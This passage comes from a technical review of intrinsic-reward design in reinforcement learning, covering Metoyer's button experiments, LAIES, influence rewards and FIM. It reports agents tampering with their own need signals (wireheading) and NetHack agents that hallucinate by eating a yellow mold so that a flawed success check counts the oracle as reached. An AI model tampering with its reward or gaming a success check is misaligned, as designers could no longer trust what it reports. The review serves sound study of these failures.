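When the agent adds these up over an episode, everything in the middle cancels:

total bonus = D(start) − D(end) ≤ 0.75

Discounting doesn't raise this ceiling. Growing needs produce small negative rewards, and relieving them later only pays back what the agent lost.

In the tampering condition, an action that normally does nothing sets all three needs to zero. Taking it at the first step earns the whole 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, D reaches 0.03 after 16 steps, and taking the action again earns another 0.03. The needs are state features that the agent observes, and this action is the easiest way to change them. Metoyer calls its use wireheading, a term for tampering with one's own reward channel.

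The main task was DoorKey-8x8, a key-and-door map in MiniGrid with a limit of 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t gives a reward of 1 − 0.9·t/640, or about 0.98 for a typical shortest route of 17 steps. A failed episode scores at most 0.75 in total, regardless of what the agent presses. The agent's needs also grow on the way to the goal, which can turn the bonus negative, so Metoyer replayed solutions on 200 layouts of each task. At every growth rate used in training, every layout had at least one solution that scored above 0.75. At the fastest rate, the agent sometimes had to drop the key and pick it up again to do this. When the button was available, the best solution found was to press it once or twice and then go to the goal.

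### What the agents did with the button

Metoyer trained 20 agents in each of four settings, with and without the button, using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. Half the settings used advantage normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience and is unrelated to rescaling features. An agent counted as solving the task if it succeeded at least 90 percent of the time at the end of training.

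| Growth of needs per step | Advantage normalisation | Solved without button | Solved with button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

On a second map, KeyCorridorS3R1, all 20 agents solved the task without the button and none with it.

The agents' choices remained close to random throughout, too unfocused to call an addiction to the button. With seven actions available, an agent acting at random would press the button on 14.3 percent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on only 6 to 10 percent of steps at the slower growth rate and on 19 to 27 percent at the faster rate. They picked up the key in most episodes, opened the door in about one in six, and usually ran out of time. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, and that this is a safer description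 than saying it learned to tamper.

When replayed on the 200 layouts, the agents earned 93 to 96 percent of the maximum bonus, but their total return, including task reward, was less than half that of the best solutions. Their behaviour falls far short of maximising the composite reward, so it is not a hack in the strict sense used by Lidayan and colleagues.

Metoyer's untested explanation is that the frequent small rewards from pressing the button may mask the rare reward from the goal. Random play presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps the needs low and probably secures most of the bonus before the agent has learned anything. Nearly all the agents did reach the goal by chance, half of them within about the first 27,000 of their 2 million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had first partly learned the task.

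Adding the button made the bonus harmful. At the slower growth rate with advantage normalisation, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey on the task reward alone. All 20 solved it with the bonus, but only 1 did when the button was also present.

Penalizing each press reversed the damage when the penalty was large enough. Only 3 of 20 agents solved the task at a penalty of 0.01, but all 20 did at 0.1 and at 1. Metoyer had predicted that agents would go on pressing at 0.1. In an exact calculation on a smaller, simplified map, pressing stopped being worthwhile at a penalty of about 0.011, so the penalty did not have to be close to the 0.75 reward for the first press. Agents still learned more slowly at 0.1 than without a button. This method also requires the designer to know which action is the shortcut, which is easy for a planted button and much harder for a lamp or the agent's own position.

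### What the ceiling changes

Capping the movement bonus changes which policy is best. If the bonus in the room with the plate were capped at 5 per episode, pacing would earn at most 5 and opening the door at least 10, whatever the value of α, so the agent would no longer have an incentive to abandon the task.

In one of Metoyer's comparisons, with advantage normalisation off and no button, every agent that received a fixed bonus for each event, with no cap, learned to farm the bonus. These agents picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned a bonus of 77. Under the same learning settings, none of the agents with the capped reward learned to farm it.

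With advantage normalisation on, even agents with the capped reward began to drop the key and pick it up again. More agents did this when their needs grew faster, from none of 20 at a growth rate of 1/160 to 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The behaviour earned a poor bonus because the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. At a still faster growth rate, agents that did this ended episodes with a bonus between −1.54 and −1.27. On KeyCorridorS3R1, agents picked the key up repeatedly early in training but had almost all stopped by the end, contrary to Metoyer's prediction.

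A ceiling is therefore a guarantee about the best policy, and it holds only for a learner that finds a policy close to that one. In the button experiments, the bonus was nearly used up before the agent had done anything useful, so the bonus gave no guidance towards the door.

### Searching for a better reward

A human designer chose the needs and their sizes in that experiment. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer asked whether an automatic search would find a reward that resists tampering. Each candidate reward had a weight, a relief size and a refill rate for each of four needs (new views, pickups, drops and toggles), twelve numbers in all. One search drew 120 candidates at random, and the other tested 120 with CMA-ES, which shifts its sampling towards candidates that have done well. A candidate's score was the average success rate throughout training on two MiniGrid tasks.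 The searches and the retests of the finalists took 1,560 training runs.

The reward selected from the CMA-ES search gives a bonus for the first pickup, drop and toggle of each episode. On the task kept out of the search, it did better than the reward from the random search, with an average success rate over training of 0.457 against 0.298, but worse than the hand-designed reward that singled out the key and the locked door. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that giving each bonus only once lowers performance on this map because the map has several doors. The agent may use up its only toggle bonus on the door to the room with the key, leaving none for the locked door.

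For the tampering test, Metoyer added the button to DoorKey-8x8 and predicted the result from one number. With the selected weights, a reset at the first step pays 0.64. Because this is positive, the prediction was that learning would collapse, and it did:

| | Without button | With button |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average success rate over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
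| Average bonus per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |

Agents with only the task reward averaged 0.286 on this map, so the searched reward with a button was again worse than no bonus. The button raised the agents' bonus by only 0.045 per episode (last row), while a quick solution earns nearly 1.

The search offered no protection because the button did not exist during the search, so a candidate's response to a reset could not help or hurt its chances of selection. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for selection, though this would not help against unforeseen ones.

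### Hallucinating the goal

An agent in the dungeon game NetHack found such an exploit. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) built an intrinsic reward from a language model's judgement. They showed Llama 2 pairs of the short messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens", and asked which was the better sign of progress. A second network learned to score each message to fit these preferences. Whenever a message with a score above a threshold appears, the agent receives that score divided by the cube of the number of times the message has already come up in the episode. Without this division, agents in one task endlessly tried to use objects that their action set did not let them use.

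The reward reflects a kind of knowledge that change-based rewards lack, so it is higher when a door opens than when the agent bumps into a wall. Agents trained on it alone achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. They were also less likely to gain points by killing their own pet, which they did in 33 percent of games, compared with 99 percent for agents trained on the score.

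The exploit appeared in a task that gives a reward of 50 for standing next to the oracle, a character who lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Agents given only the task reward or only the intrinsic reward never found the oracle. Agents given both rewards succeeded about 30 percent of the time, but the successful agents almost never left the first level.

The environment registers success when the oracle's symbol is next to the agent's symbol on the screen. The agents learned to stay alive for thousands of steps until a yellow mold monster appeared. They then killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as random characters from elsewhere in the game, so the agents stood beside a monster without attacking until it looked like the oracle.

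*Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a post by D'Oro for a general audience, describes the discovery. A reader who knew the game objected that, with some 385 kinds of monster, the agent would need about 137 turns next to an enemy to have a 30 percent chance of seeing the oracle, and a beginner's character would not survive that long. The paper's other lead author looked again and found that pressing Enter changes the hallucinated appearance without letting time pass in the game, so the agent could press it repeatedly while the monster stood still.

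Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which an agent behaves acceptably when it optimises either of two rewards alone but becomes misaligned when it optimises their sum. In Metoyer's experiments, the agents collected the intrinsic reward and neglected the task reward. The NetHack agents instead gamed the task reward, which required survival skills they learned from the intrinsic reward.

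The claim that each reward is harmless alone is weaker for the task reward than for the intrinsic one. The success check was flawed from the start, but agents trained only on the task reward learned nothing, so they had no opportunity to exploit the flaw. That took a more capable agent. D'Oro similarly argues that the added capabilities gave the agent more ways to exploit the task reward.

Capability explains only part of this behavior. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model while keeping nearly the same meaning, the resulting agents went down through the dungeon to look for the real oracle. In a separate experiment, they kept the original wording but did not count success during a hallucination. Some agents then found the oracle legitimately, though less often than agents had previously hallucinated it.

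## Features picked by hand: hide-and-seek and lazy agents

The most direct way to stop an agent from exploiting easily influenced features is to leave them out of its intrinsic reward, so that it gains nothing by changing them. This requires no learned weights or search, but someone has to choose which features count. Researchers chose them by hand in two multi-agent projects, one with boxes in a simulated playground and the other with soldiers and footballers.

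### Boxes in a playground

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders received a reward of 1 while all of them were hidden and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. No reward depended on the boxes, but after about 25 million episodes the hiders learned to build shelters from them, because a shelter blocks the seekers' view.

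The researchers then tested whether an exploration bonus would also get agents to use the boxes. The bonus depended on visit counts:

r_int = 0.1 / √N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of times the state s has come up, so rarely visited states pay more. Agents and objects started in one quarter of the play area, which left the agents new places to explore. Baker and colleagues compared three choices of the features that make up s:

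- the two-dimensional location of the boxes, with a single agent
- the location, rotation and velocity of the boxes, with a single agent
- everything the agents observe, with one to three agents

When only box locations were counted, the agent consistently handled the boxes and learned to navigate, and both it and the boxes moved further than in the other two versions. With more features, the agent moved substantially less, and the boxes' movement fell even more. Baker and colleagues call this "a severe limitation", because in a complex environment the designer has to pick out by hand the features that matter for the desired behaviour. On the full observation, random network distillation did slightly better than counting.

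The evidence comes from three training runs per version. The third version also changed the number of agents, so the features may not explain all of that drop. The first two versions make a cleaner comparison because both had one agent and counted only features of the boxes.

### Why more features meant less movement

The way visits are counted may explain this result, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. If the counts track only box locations, an agent that walks around without moving a box stays in the same state. As that state's visit count N rises, the bonus shrinks, and the agent can restore it only by moving a box somewhere new.

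The counting method divides each number into 30 bins, so a single box has 30 × 30 = 900 possible locations. Adding an angle and two velocity components gives it 30⁵ states, or about 24 million. The agent can reach many of these by nudging or spinning the box in place. Baker and colleagues measured the boxes' net movement, which such nudges barely affect.

The full observation adds the agent's own position and velocity and the readings of 30 distance sensors, so turning on the spot is enough to make nearly every state new. Each step then earns a bonus of about 0.1 whatever the agent does, and walking earns nothing extra. This may explain why the agents themselves also moved less. The step counter in MiniHack likewise disabled NovelD's visit counts by making every state new.

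Movement is only a stand-in for useful behaviour, so Baker and colleagues also retrained the agents on five test tasks. Agents that had learned from their bonus to handle boxes more skilfully did better on three of the five. In a construction task they learned faster at first but were possibly more likely to fail later. They did worse at counting boxes that slide out of sight behind a wall, a task that may have little to do with moving objects. The best features for the bonus therefore depended on what the agent had to do afterwards.

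Nobody had to choose features for hide-and-seek itself, because competition gave the agents a reason to use the boxes. But with the standard settings, the hiders needed 132 million episodes, or almost 32 billion frames, to learn to lock the ramps away from the seekers. The agents also exploited flaws in the simulator. Seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator lets an agent push itself along while it grips the box beneath it.

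### Teams that avoid the fight

In the second project, *Lazy Agents*, the researchers wanted to stop agents from doing nothing. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) had earlier used the term "lazy agent" for a problem in teams that share one reward, and attributed it to each agent's limited view. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the problem can arise after one agent has learned something useful. A second agent that experiments may disrupt the first agent's behavior and lower the shared reward, so the second agent learns to stay inactive.

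Sparse reward can make a whole team inactive. In the StarCraft tasks used by Park and colleagues, a win earns 1 and a loss costs 1, both at the end of the battle. Suppose that a battle that runs out of time earns 0. A team that wins a fight with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

from fighting and 0 from keeping away. Fighting is worthwhile only when p is above one half, and an untrained team facing a stronger enemy is nowhere near that. Park and colleagues note that QMIX with sparse reward often settles on avoiding conflict and playing for a tie.

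Penalising a timeout as heavily as a defeat, as *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) does, may not stop agents from running away, because discounting shrinks later penalties more. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 is worth about 0.61 at the start of the battle if the team is defeated at step 50, but only about 0.22 if the battle times out at step 150, so running away still looks better to a team that has never won.

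Avoidance is not the best policy under either reward, because a team that has learned to win earns more by winning. Avoidance is a failure to explore rather than a hack in the strict sense, and it occurs without any intrinsic reward.

More recent methods still have this problem. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) tested IPPO, in which every agent learns separately with PPO, on StarCraft tasks with sparse reward. IPPO never won on three of the standard maps. It won some battles in a newer version of the tasks that randomises the soldiers and their starting positions, possibly because the randomness makes agents explore more widely.

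### Internal and external state

In *Lazy Agents*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023) proposed LAIES (Lazy Agents Avoidance through Influencing External States). It divides the features of the state into an internal state, which describes the agents, and an external state, which describes the world outside them. According to Park and colleagues, the external features in StarCraft are the enemies' health, shields and positions. In Google Research Football, a simulated football game, they are the positions and directions of the opponents and the ball.

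An agent is fully lazy at a given step if its action has no causal effect on the next external state. A team is fully lazy if its members' combined action has no such effect. Soldiers who walk in circles far from the enemy are fully lazy, even though they keep changing their own positions.

Observing what follows an action is not enough to establish its effect, because the situation influences both the agent's choice of action and what happens next. Liu and colleagues therefore use do-calculus, a set of rules for working out what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. Normally this means averaging over every situation that could have influenced both the action and the outcome. During centralised training, however, the learning system has access to the state, the history and the teammates' actions at that step, so the calculation needs to cover only that one situation.

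It still cannot replay the moment with a different action. LAIES therefore learns a transition model, which predicts the next external state from the current state, the history and the actions of all agents. The system asks the model for the outcome of the action the agent took and for the outcomes of every other action it could have taken, with the teammates' actions held fixed. The effect is the squared difference:

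effect = ‖ŝ(action taken) − average of ŝ(other actions)‖²

where ŝ is the predicted external state.

Suppose a soldier has six actions. One is a shot that lowers an enemy's health from 0.5 to 0.4, and the others change nothing outside the team. If the soldier shoots, the enemy's health averages 0.5 over the five alternatives, so the effect is (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01. If it walks away, the alternatives include the shot and average 0.48, so the effect is (0.5 − 0.48)² = 0.0004.

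Walking away also has a small effect, because passing up a shot changes the outcome relative to taking it, and squaring the difference removes its sign. The effect is zero only when the soldier's choice doesn't change the prediction, as when the enemy is out of reach. Park and colleagues instead compare the sizes of the changes, so an agent that passes up a shot gets a negative value.

LAIES builds two intrinsic rewards from these comparisons. Individual diligence rewards the effect of each agent's own action, and collaborative diligence rewards the effect of the team's joint action. The two rewards can differ. If two soldiers fire at an enemy that one shot would kill, the enemy would have died even if one of them had not fired. Neither soldier has an individual effect, so by the definition both are fully lazy at that moment. Their joint action does have an effect, because the enemy would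 have survived if neither had fired.

A team that has never won can find these rewards much more easily than the task reward, because a soldier only has to come within reach of an enemy once, whereas the task reward requires the whole team to win a battle.

### Results on StarCraft and football

Liu and colleagues reported that LAIES did better than earlier methods on sparse-reward versions of StarCraft and Google Research Football. They present it as an addition to existing learning algorithms, including those that learn values, like QMIX, and those that adjust the policy directly.

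Park and colleagues later ran LAIES with its original code and settings to compare it with their own method. It was competitive on some StarCraft maps but struggled on two difficult ones, one where three long-range Stalkers face five close-range Zealots and another where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings. In football, some of the older methods did well when play started near the opponents' goal but largely failed when the team had to cross the whole field first.

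"Sparse reward" does not always mean the same thing in StarCraft papers, so comparing their results requires care. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* distinguishes a sparse setting, in which a win earns 200, from a super-sparse one, in which it earns 1. Two exploration methods that had done well in their original, partly sparse settings struggled to learn in the super-sparse one. The smaller reward alone could hurt a method run with its original settings, because an intrinsic reward scale tuned for wins worth 200 may be far too large for wins worth 1.

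### What the split excludes and what it lets through

The main advantage of the split is that it removes the agents' own positions from the bonus starting at the first step of training, before the system has collected any data or the team has won a battle.

However, someone has to know which state features describe the agent itself and which describe its surroundings. This is easy in StarCraft, where the state is a list of numbers labelled by soldier, and harder when the state is an image. The boundary can also shift while the agent acts. A hide-and-seek agent can carry a box, and a seeker surfing on a box moves the box along with itself. The box's position is then as easy for the agent to change as its own, so an agent rewarded for changes in box position would earn reward just by moving back and forth with the box.

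The split is also too coarse to explain the results with the boxes. Rotation and velocity are as external as location, yet adding them to the count made the agent move the boxes less. The split gives no basis for choosing among external features, as Baker and colleagues had to do.

LAIES gives equal weight to every feature of the external state. With 24 Zerglings on the map, each described by its health and two coordinates, that state has 72 features, 48 of which are coordinates. But the team wins by killing Zerglings, not by moving them around. Park and colleagues blame this lack of focus for the poor results on the two difficult maps. Squaring the differences helps a little, because one large change then earns more reward than several small ones that add up to the same amount, but it gives the team no reason to keep attacking an enemy it has already wounded.

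Some external features may also be easy to influence. If enemies chase a retreating soldier, the retreat changes their positions, and the soldier earns a bonus for running away. In football, attackers can earn a similar bonus when a defender follows them. Park and colleagues measured how varied the changes in each feature were, on a scale from 0 to 1. One defender's direction of movement scored 0.96, compared with 0.82 and 0.78 for the team's own two players. The goalkeeper's position scored only 0.27. These scores don't prove that the attackers influenced the defender, who might turn just as often with no attackers nearby, but they do show that a feature isn't hard to change just because it is external.

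### Useful agents that count as lazy

Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. Their method assumes that someone can divide the state into internal and external parts, and an agent may be lazy in ways unrelated to the external state.

The definition can also wrongly count a useful agent as lazy. On one StarCraft map, the team includes a Medivac, an aircraft that heals soldiers and cannot attack. Healing changes a teammate's health, which is part of the internal state, so the Medivac gets no bonus for healing. The one-step comparison causes a similar problem for a soldier who moves into a good position and shoots ten steps later. The shot brings a bonus, but the move that made it possible does not unless the enemy reacts at once. The learning algorithm can pass credit back to the move, but only after the soldier has tried the whole sequence.

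*Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) proposes identifying lazy agents differently, by testing for a causal relation between what an agent observes and the team's reward. This test does not require dividing the state, and a Medivac whose healing helps the team win could pass it. However, it needs rewards that vary. If a team has lost every battle so far, it has received the same reward each time, so there is no variation in reward to relate to an agent's observations. LAIES can still compute its bonus in that situation.

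### Handing the choice to something else

Other researchers have tried to explore StarCraft without hand-picked features. In *Exploration via Joint Policy Diversity for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Tasks*, Xu et al. (2023) encourage a team to behave differently from its earlier policies. They report the first winning strategies learned without domain knowledge on the sparse-reward map with three Stalkers and five Zealots, one of the two maps where LAIES struggled in the later comparison.

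Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys*, keep the task knowledge but get it from a language model. The model reads a short description of the task and of the numbers in the state, and writes small programs that recognise key states, which are intermediate situations on the way to success. It usually needs no more than three calls per task. The features that each program uses then determine the intrinsic reward:

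r_int = (distance to the key state before the step) − (distance after it)

The system measures this distance only in the chosen features. On StarCraft with sparse reward, the method matched or beat QMIX trained with frequent rewards.

This reward can safely include an agent's own position where LAIES has to exclude it. In the earlier room, where standing on a plate opens a door, a key state could be "the agent is on the plate". The agent then gains as much reward for a step towards the plate as it loses for a step away, so pacing back and forth earns nothing overall, but the reward still guides the agent to the plate. This works only while the target stays the same. The system assigns each stretch of an episode to the key state that ends it, so by the formula alone, an agent that moved back and forth between two key states could earn a reward in both directions.

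The language model can also choose badly. Qu and colleagues tested this by removing some key states and adding irrelevant ones, and the agents still performed well.

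## Two agents and two boxes: weighting features by how varied their changes are

LAIES relies on a person to specify which features lie outside the agents, and it weights those features equally. The Focusing Influence Mechanism (FIM), which Park and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, instead computes a weight for every feature from the agents' experience, giving higher weights to features whose observed changes are less varied. Park and colleagues demonstrate the method on Push-2-Box, a grid world with two agents and two boxes.

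### Influence on a teammate

Earlier influence rewards for teams measured how agents affect one another. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent when its action changes what another agent is likely to do next:

influence = KL( p(other's action | own action) ‖ p(other's action) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The second distribution is an average over the actions the agent could have taken. Suppose another agent turns left or right equally often on average, but turns left 90 percent of the time after the first agent makes a certain move. The reward for that move is then 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

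Jaques and colleagues tested this in two games where agents share a limited supply of apples and each can gain in the short run by not cooperating. Groups that included agents with the influence reward collected more apples in total. In one game, the agent with this reward walked only when it was going after an apple, so another agent could infer from its movement that there was an apple out of view. The reward made this agent move less, because movement influences others only if it carries information.

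*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the formula doesn't depend on whether the influence helps anyone. Blocking another agent's path could earn the same 0.37 as leading it to an apple. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative. In a second version, they rewarded only influence through messages. The receiving agent learned how to act from the task reward alone, so it had no reason to respond to a message that didn't help it.

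Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, reward an agent for influencing its teammate's next state, such as its position:

influence = log [ p(teammate's next state | both agents' states and actions) / p(teammate's next state | teammate's own state and action) ]

Suppose a door opens only while someone stands on a switch, and a teammate walking into the door has got through one time in ten. When the agent stands on the switch and the teammate gets through, the agent earns a reward of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. A variant replaces the logarithm with 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and multiplies it by the estimated value to the teammate of the resulting state, so the agent earns almost nothing for opening a door to a room that is worthless to the teammate.

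Wang and colleagues compared the two rewards in a maze with three doors, only one of which led to the task reward. After 7,400 training updates, the plain influence reward was still about equally high at all three doors. The value-based reward was highest at the correct door, and the agents trained on it did better. In tasks where every interaction served the goal, agents trained on the plain influence reward did better.

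Another of their tasks had a single box, too heavy to move unless both agents pushed it in the same direction at once. Agents using other exploration methods struggled to earn any reward, while those using either influence reward were considerably more successful. An agent can advance a cell while pushing the box only if its teammate pushes too. Moving the box therefore counts as influencing the teammate's position, even though neither formula includes the box.

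### A second box

Push-2-Box adds a second box and lets a single agent move either one. The state's eight features are the horizontal and vertical positions of the two agents and two boxes. Each agent sees all of these features and can step in any of eight directions. A box moves one cell when one agent pushes it and two cells when both do. The team receives 100 if a box reaches a wall within the time limit and −1 if neither does.

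The agents can now split up, which they could not do with one heavy box. Suppose both boxes are 12 cells from a wall and ten steps remain. If the agents push different boxes, both boxes end up two cells short of the wall, but if they push the same box, it reaches the wall in six steps.

FIM's intrinsic reward starts from the influence of the agents on each feature. As in LAIES, a learned model predicts what would follow each of an agent's possible actions while the teammate's action stays fixed. For each feature, FIM takes the size of the change predicted for the actual action and subtracts the average over all the possible ones:

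Inf_d = Σ_i ( |ŝ_d(actions taken) − s_d| − average over agent i's actions of |ŝ_d − s_d| )

Here ŝ_d is the predicted next value of feature d, and the sum runs over the agents. If only one of an agent's eight moves would push a box, pushing it alone gives an influence of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 on the box's position.

### Why equal weights fail

If every feature has a weight of 1, the agents also get intrinsic reward for influencing their own positions. Park and colleagues found that the agents then spread their influence over these positions and put too little effort into the boxes.

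The formula can lead to this. Of the eight moves, six change an agent's horizontal position and six change its vertical position, so the average change in each is 0.75. A diagonal step changes both by 1 and earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A straight step changes only one and earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Suppose an agent can push a box only by stepping straight into it, and both then move one cell. Pushing earns 0.875 for the box and −0.5 for the agent's position, a total of 0.375. Walking diagonally through empty space earns more, and the agent can do it from the first step without finding a box.

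Success also ends the episode, so the agents stop earning the bonus. Park and colleagues set the intrinsic reward scale α to 5 on this task, so two agents walking diagonally would earn 5 per step. Another 21 steps of walking would earn more than the 101 points that separate success from failure. With enough time left, not finishing would be the best policy for the combined reward, which makes it a hack in the strict sense.

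### Rescaling the features

To find better weights, FIM first divides each feature by its average change, so that the feature's units don't affect how varied its changes seem. If an agent moves one cell left or right at every step and a box moves one cell once in fifty steps, their average changes are 1 and 1/50 = 0.02. After the division, each of the agent's moves counts as 1 and the box's single move counts as 1/0.02 = 50, so both features change by a total of 50 over the fifty steps.

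If the intrinsic reward used these rescaled changes, one cell of box movement would add as much reward as fifty steps of walking, even with equal weights. But Park and colleagues rescale the features only to calculate the weights. Their influence term uses raw units, so one cell of box movement still counts as 1.

The weights depend on the entropy of the rescaled changes:

H_d = −Σ_x p_d(x) · log p_d(x)

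where p_d(x) is the share of steps on which feature d changed by x. The system estimates these shares from 100,000 episodes of the agents' current behaviour and rounds each change to two decimal places. With base-2 logarithms, which give entropy in bits, the agent in the example has an entropy of 1 bit if left and right are equally likely. The box stays still on 98 percent of steps and moves either way on 1 percent each, which gives about 0.16 bits.

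These figures would be the same without the division, because entropy depends on how often each change occurs, not how large it is. The division matters because of the rounding. If one cell were recorded as 0.004, every step would round to 0.00, and the agent's position would appear never to change. Position would then have an entropy of zero and receive the highest weight, which is the opposite of what FIM is meant to do. Dividing first makes each step 1.00.

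### From entropy to weights

The system next rescales the entropies so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A softmax function turns them into weights that sum to 1:

w_d = exp(−H_d / 0.1) / Σ_k exp(−H_k / 0.1)

If all four agent coordinates behave like the agent in the example and all four box coordinates behave like the box, each agent coordinate has a rescaled entropy of 1 and each box coordinate has a rescaled entropy of 0. Each box coordinate then gets a weight of about 0.25 and each agent coordinate about 0.00001, a ratio of e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000 to 1. The table adds up the weighted changes for one agent coordinate and one box coordinate over the fifty steps. It leaves out the comparison with other actions.

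| Changes counted in | Weights | Agent | Box | Box's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | Equal | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Rescaled units | Equal | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Raw units, as in FIM | From entropy | 0.0006 | 0.25 | 99.8% |
| Rescaled units | From entropy | 0.0006 | 12.5 | over 99.9% |

The raw units cause no problem here because all eight features are measured in cells, but they could matter in an environment that mixes units. For example, two features whose rescaled entropies differ by 0.2 have weights that differ by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so recording the less-weighted feature in units ten times smaller would reverse the order.

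Rescaling the entropies to run from 0 to 1 also discards how far apart they were. If every feature had an entropy between 1.50 and 1.56 bits, the lowest would still get 22,000 times the weight of the highest.

The agents' behaviour changes as they learn, so the system measures the entropies again every 500,000 steps and moves each weight a small part of the way towards its new value:

w_d ← (1 − φ) · w_d + φ · (new softmax weight), with φ = 0.05

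After ten updates (5 million steps), the original weight still makes up about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰) of the current one. The first estimate, which comes from agents that have learned almost nothing, therefore has a lasting effect. In larger games, Park and colleagues found that a smaller φ made the weights adapt too slowly, while a larger one changed the team's target too often.

The first version of the paper selected the features whose entropy fell below a threshold and ignored the rest, instead of weighting them all. It called the selected features the "centre of gravity", a term from the military theorist Clausewitz.

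### Keeping both agents on one box

Entropy weights direct the agents to the boxes but don't encourage them to push the same one. If each agent pushes its own box, each has an influence of 0.875, for a total of 1.75. If both push the same box, it moves two cells, but it would move only one if either agent did something else. Each agent's influence is therefore 2 − (1/8 · 2 + 7/8 · 1) = 0.875, so the total bonus is again 1.75, although only pushing together finishes the task in time.

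FIM therefore keeps an eligibility trace for each feature, a running total of past influence that fades over time. The trace determines a multiplier m_d for further influence on the same feature, and the whole intrinsic reward is

r_int = Σ_d w_d · m_d · Inf_d

The first version used the trace itself as the multiplier, kept between 1 and a maximum. The trace faded by 5 percent per step, so a push lost half its effect after about 14 steps.

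All agents share the trace for a feature, so one agent's push raises the reward for its teammate's next push on the same box. Suppose the agents have pushed for k steps, ignoring the fading and the limits. With separate boxes, each trace is 0.875k and the next step earns a total of 2 · 0.875k · 0.875, or about 1.5k, before weighting. With a shared box, the trace is 1.75k and the next step earns 1.75k · 1.75, or about 3.1k. Pushing together therefore earns twice as much. This advantage disappears once the traces of both separate boxes reach the maximum.

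### Only the full method solved the task

Park and colleagues trained agents using QMIX with different parts of the method added. Agents with only the task reward failed because they explored too little. Those with feature selection but no trace interacted more with the boxes but didn't stay with one of them. Those with the trace but equal weights had no particular target and also failed. Only the full method solved the task consistently.

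The version with equal weights is the most informative about reward hacking because it differs from the full method only in how it weights the features. If walking is the easiest behavior to keep up, encouraging agents to persist doesn't help.

LAIES also failed, even though its split between internal and external features left only the boxes to influence, so choosing the right features was not enough. It probably failed for the same reason as feature selection without a trace, which is that nothing kept both agents on one box for long enough. The LAIES settings came from other games, so a lack of tuning may explain part of the difference.

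The entropy weights can still conflict with the task because they reward moving a box, whether towards a wall or back and forth. Without the trace, two agents pushing the same box along a row would earn 5 · 0.25 · 1.75, or about 2.2 per step. About 47 extra steps of pushing would earn more than the 101 points for finishing, and fewer would be enough with the trace. But the agents would have to take time to walk around the box to push it back, and the full method's success suggests that pushing back and forth wasn't worthwhile within the time limit.

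### Rarely changing does not mean relevant

Park and colleagues support the preference for low entropy with a mathematical result, Proposition 4.1. It gives a minimum for the number of steps T that agents need before the sequence of values of feature d reaches a chosen level of variety:

T ≥ (H_target − H_start) / E_d

H_target is the desired entropy of the whole sequence, H_start is the entropy of the feature's starting value, and E_d is the highest entropy the next value can have at any step, given the present value. The proof starts from the fact that the entropy of a sequence equals the entropy of its first value plus what each later value adds, given everything before it. Knowing the whole past can't leave more uncertainty than knowing only the present, so each step adds at most E_d. After T steps, the total is at most H_start + T · E_d.

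In the earlier example, the agent's position adds at most 1 bit per step and the box's position adds about 0.16. If both start from a known place, reaching 50 bits takes at least 50 steps for the agent and about 310 for the box. Agents that behave this way take much longer to see the box in many different positions, and rewarding them for moving it can shorten that time.

The proposition doesn't establish whether the wait is worthwhile, because it doesn't include the task reward. It applies equally to an irrelevant heavy crate. Suppose Push-2-Box also contained such a crate, which moves in only one of 500 steps because both agents have to push it at once. Its entropy would be about 0.02 bits. Each crate coordinate would get about four times the weight of a box coordinate, and the crate would take two-thirds of the total weight. Pushing the crate together would give the agents the same influence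 as pushing a box together, 1.75 per step, so the intrinsic reward would be about four times as large.

Push-2-Box can't reveal this problem because its four rarely changing features are all box coordinates, and moving a box is the task. Park and colleagues also tested FIM in Overcooked, a cooking game with a similar structure. Agents can't move the soup until it is ready, so the soup's location has low entropy, and it also matters for the score. FIM raised the average score from 195.7 to 218.5. Designers often make the important step difficult, so low entropy is some evidence that a feature matters, but that follows from how they build tasks, not from the proposition.

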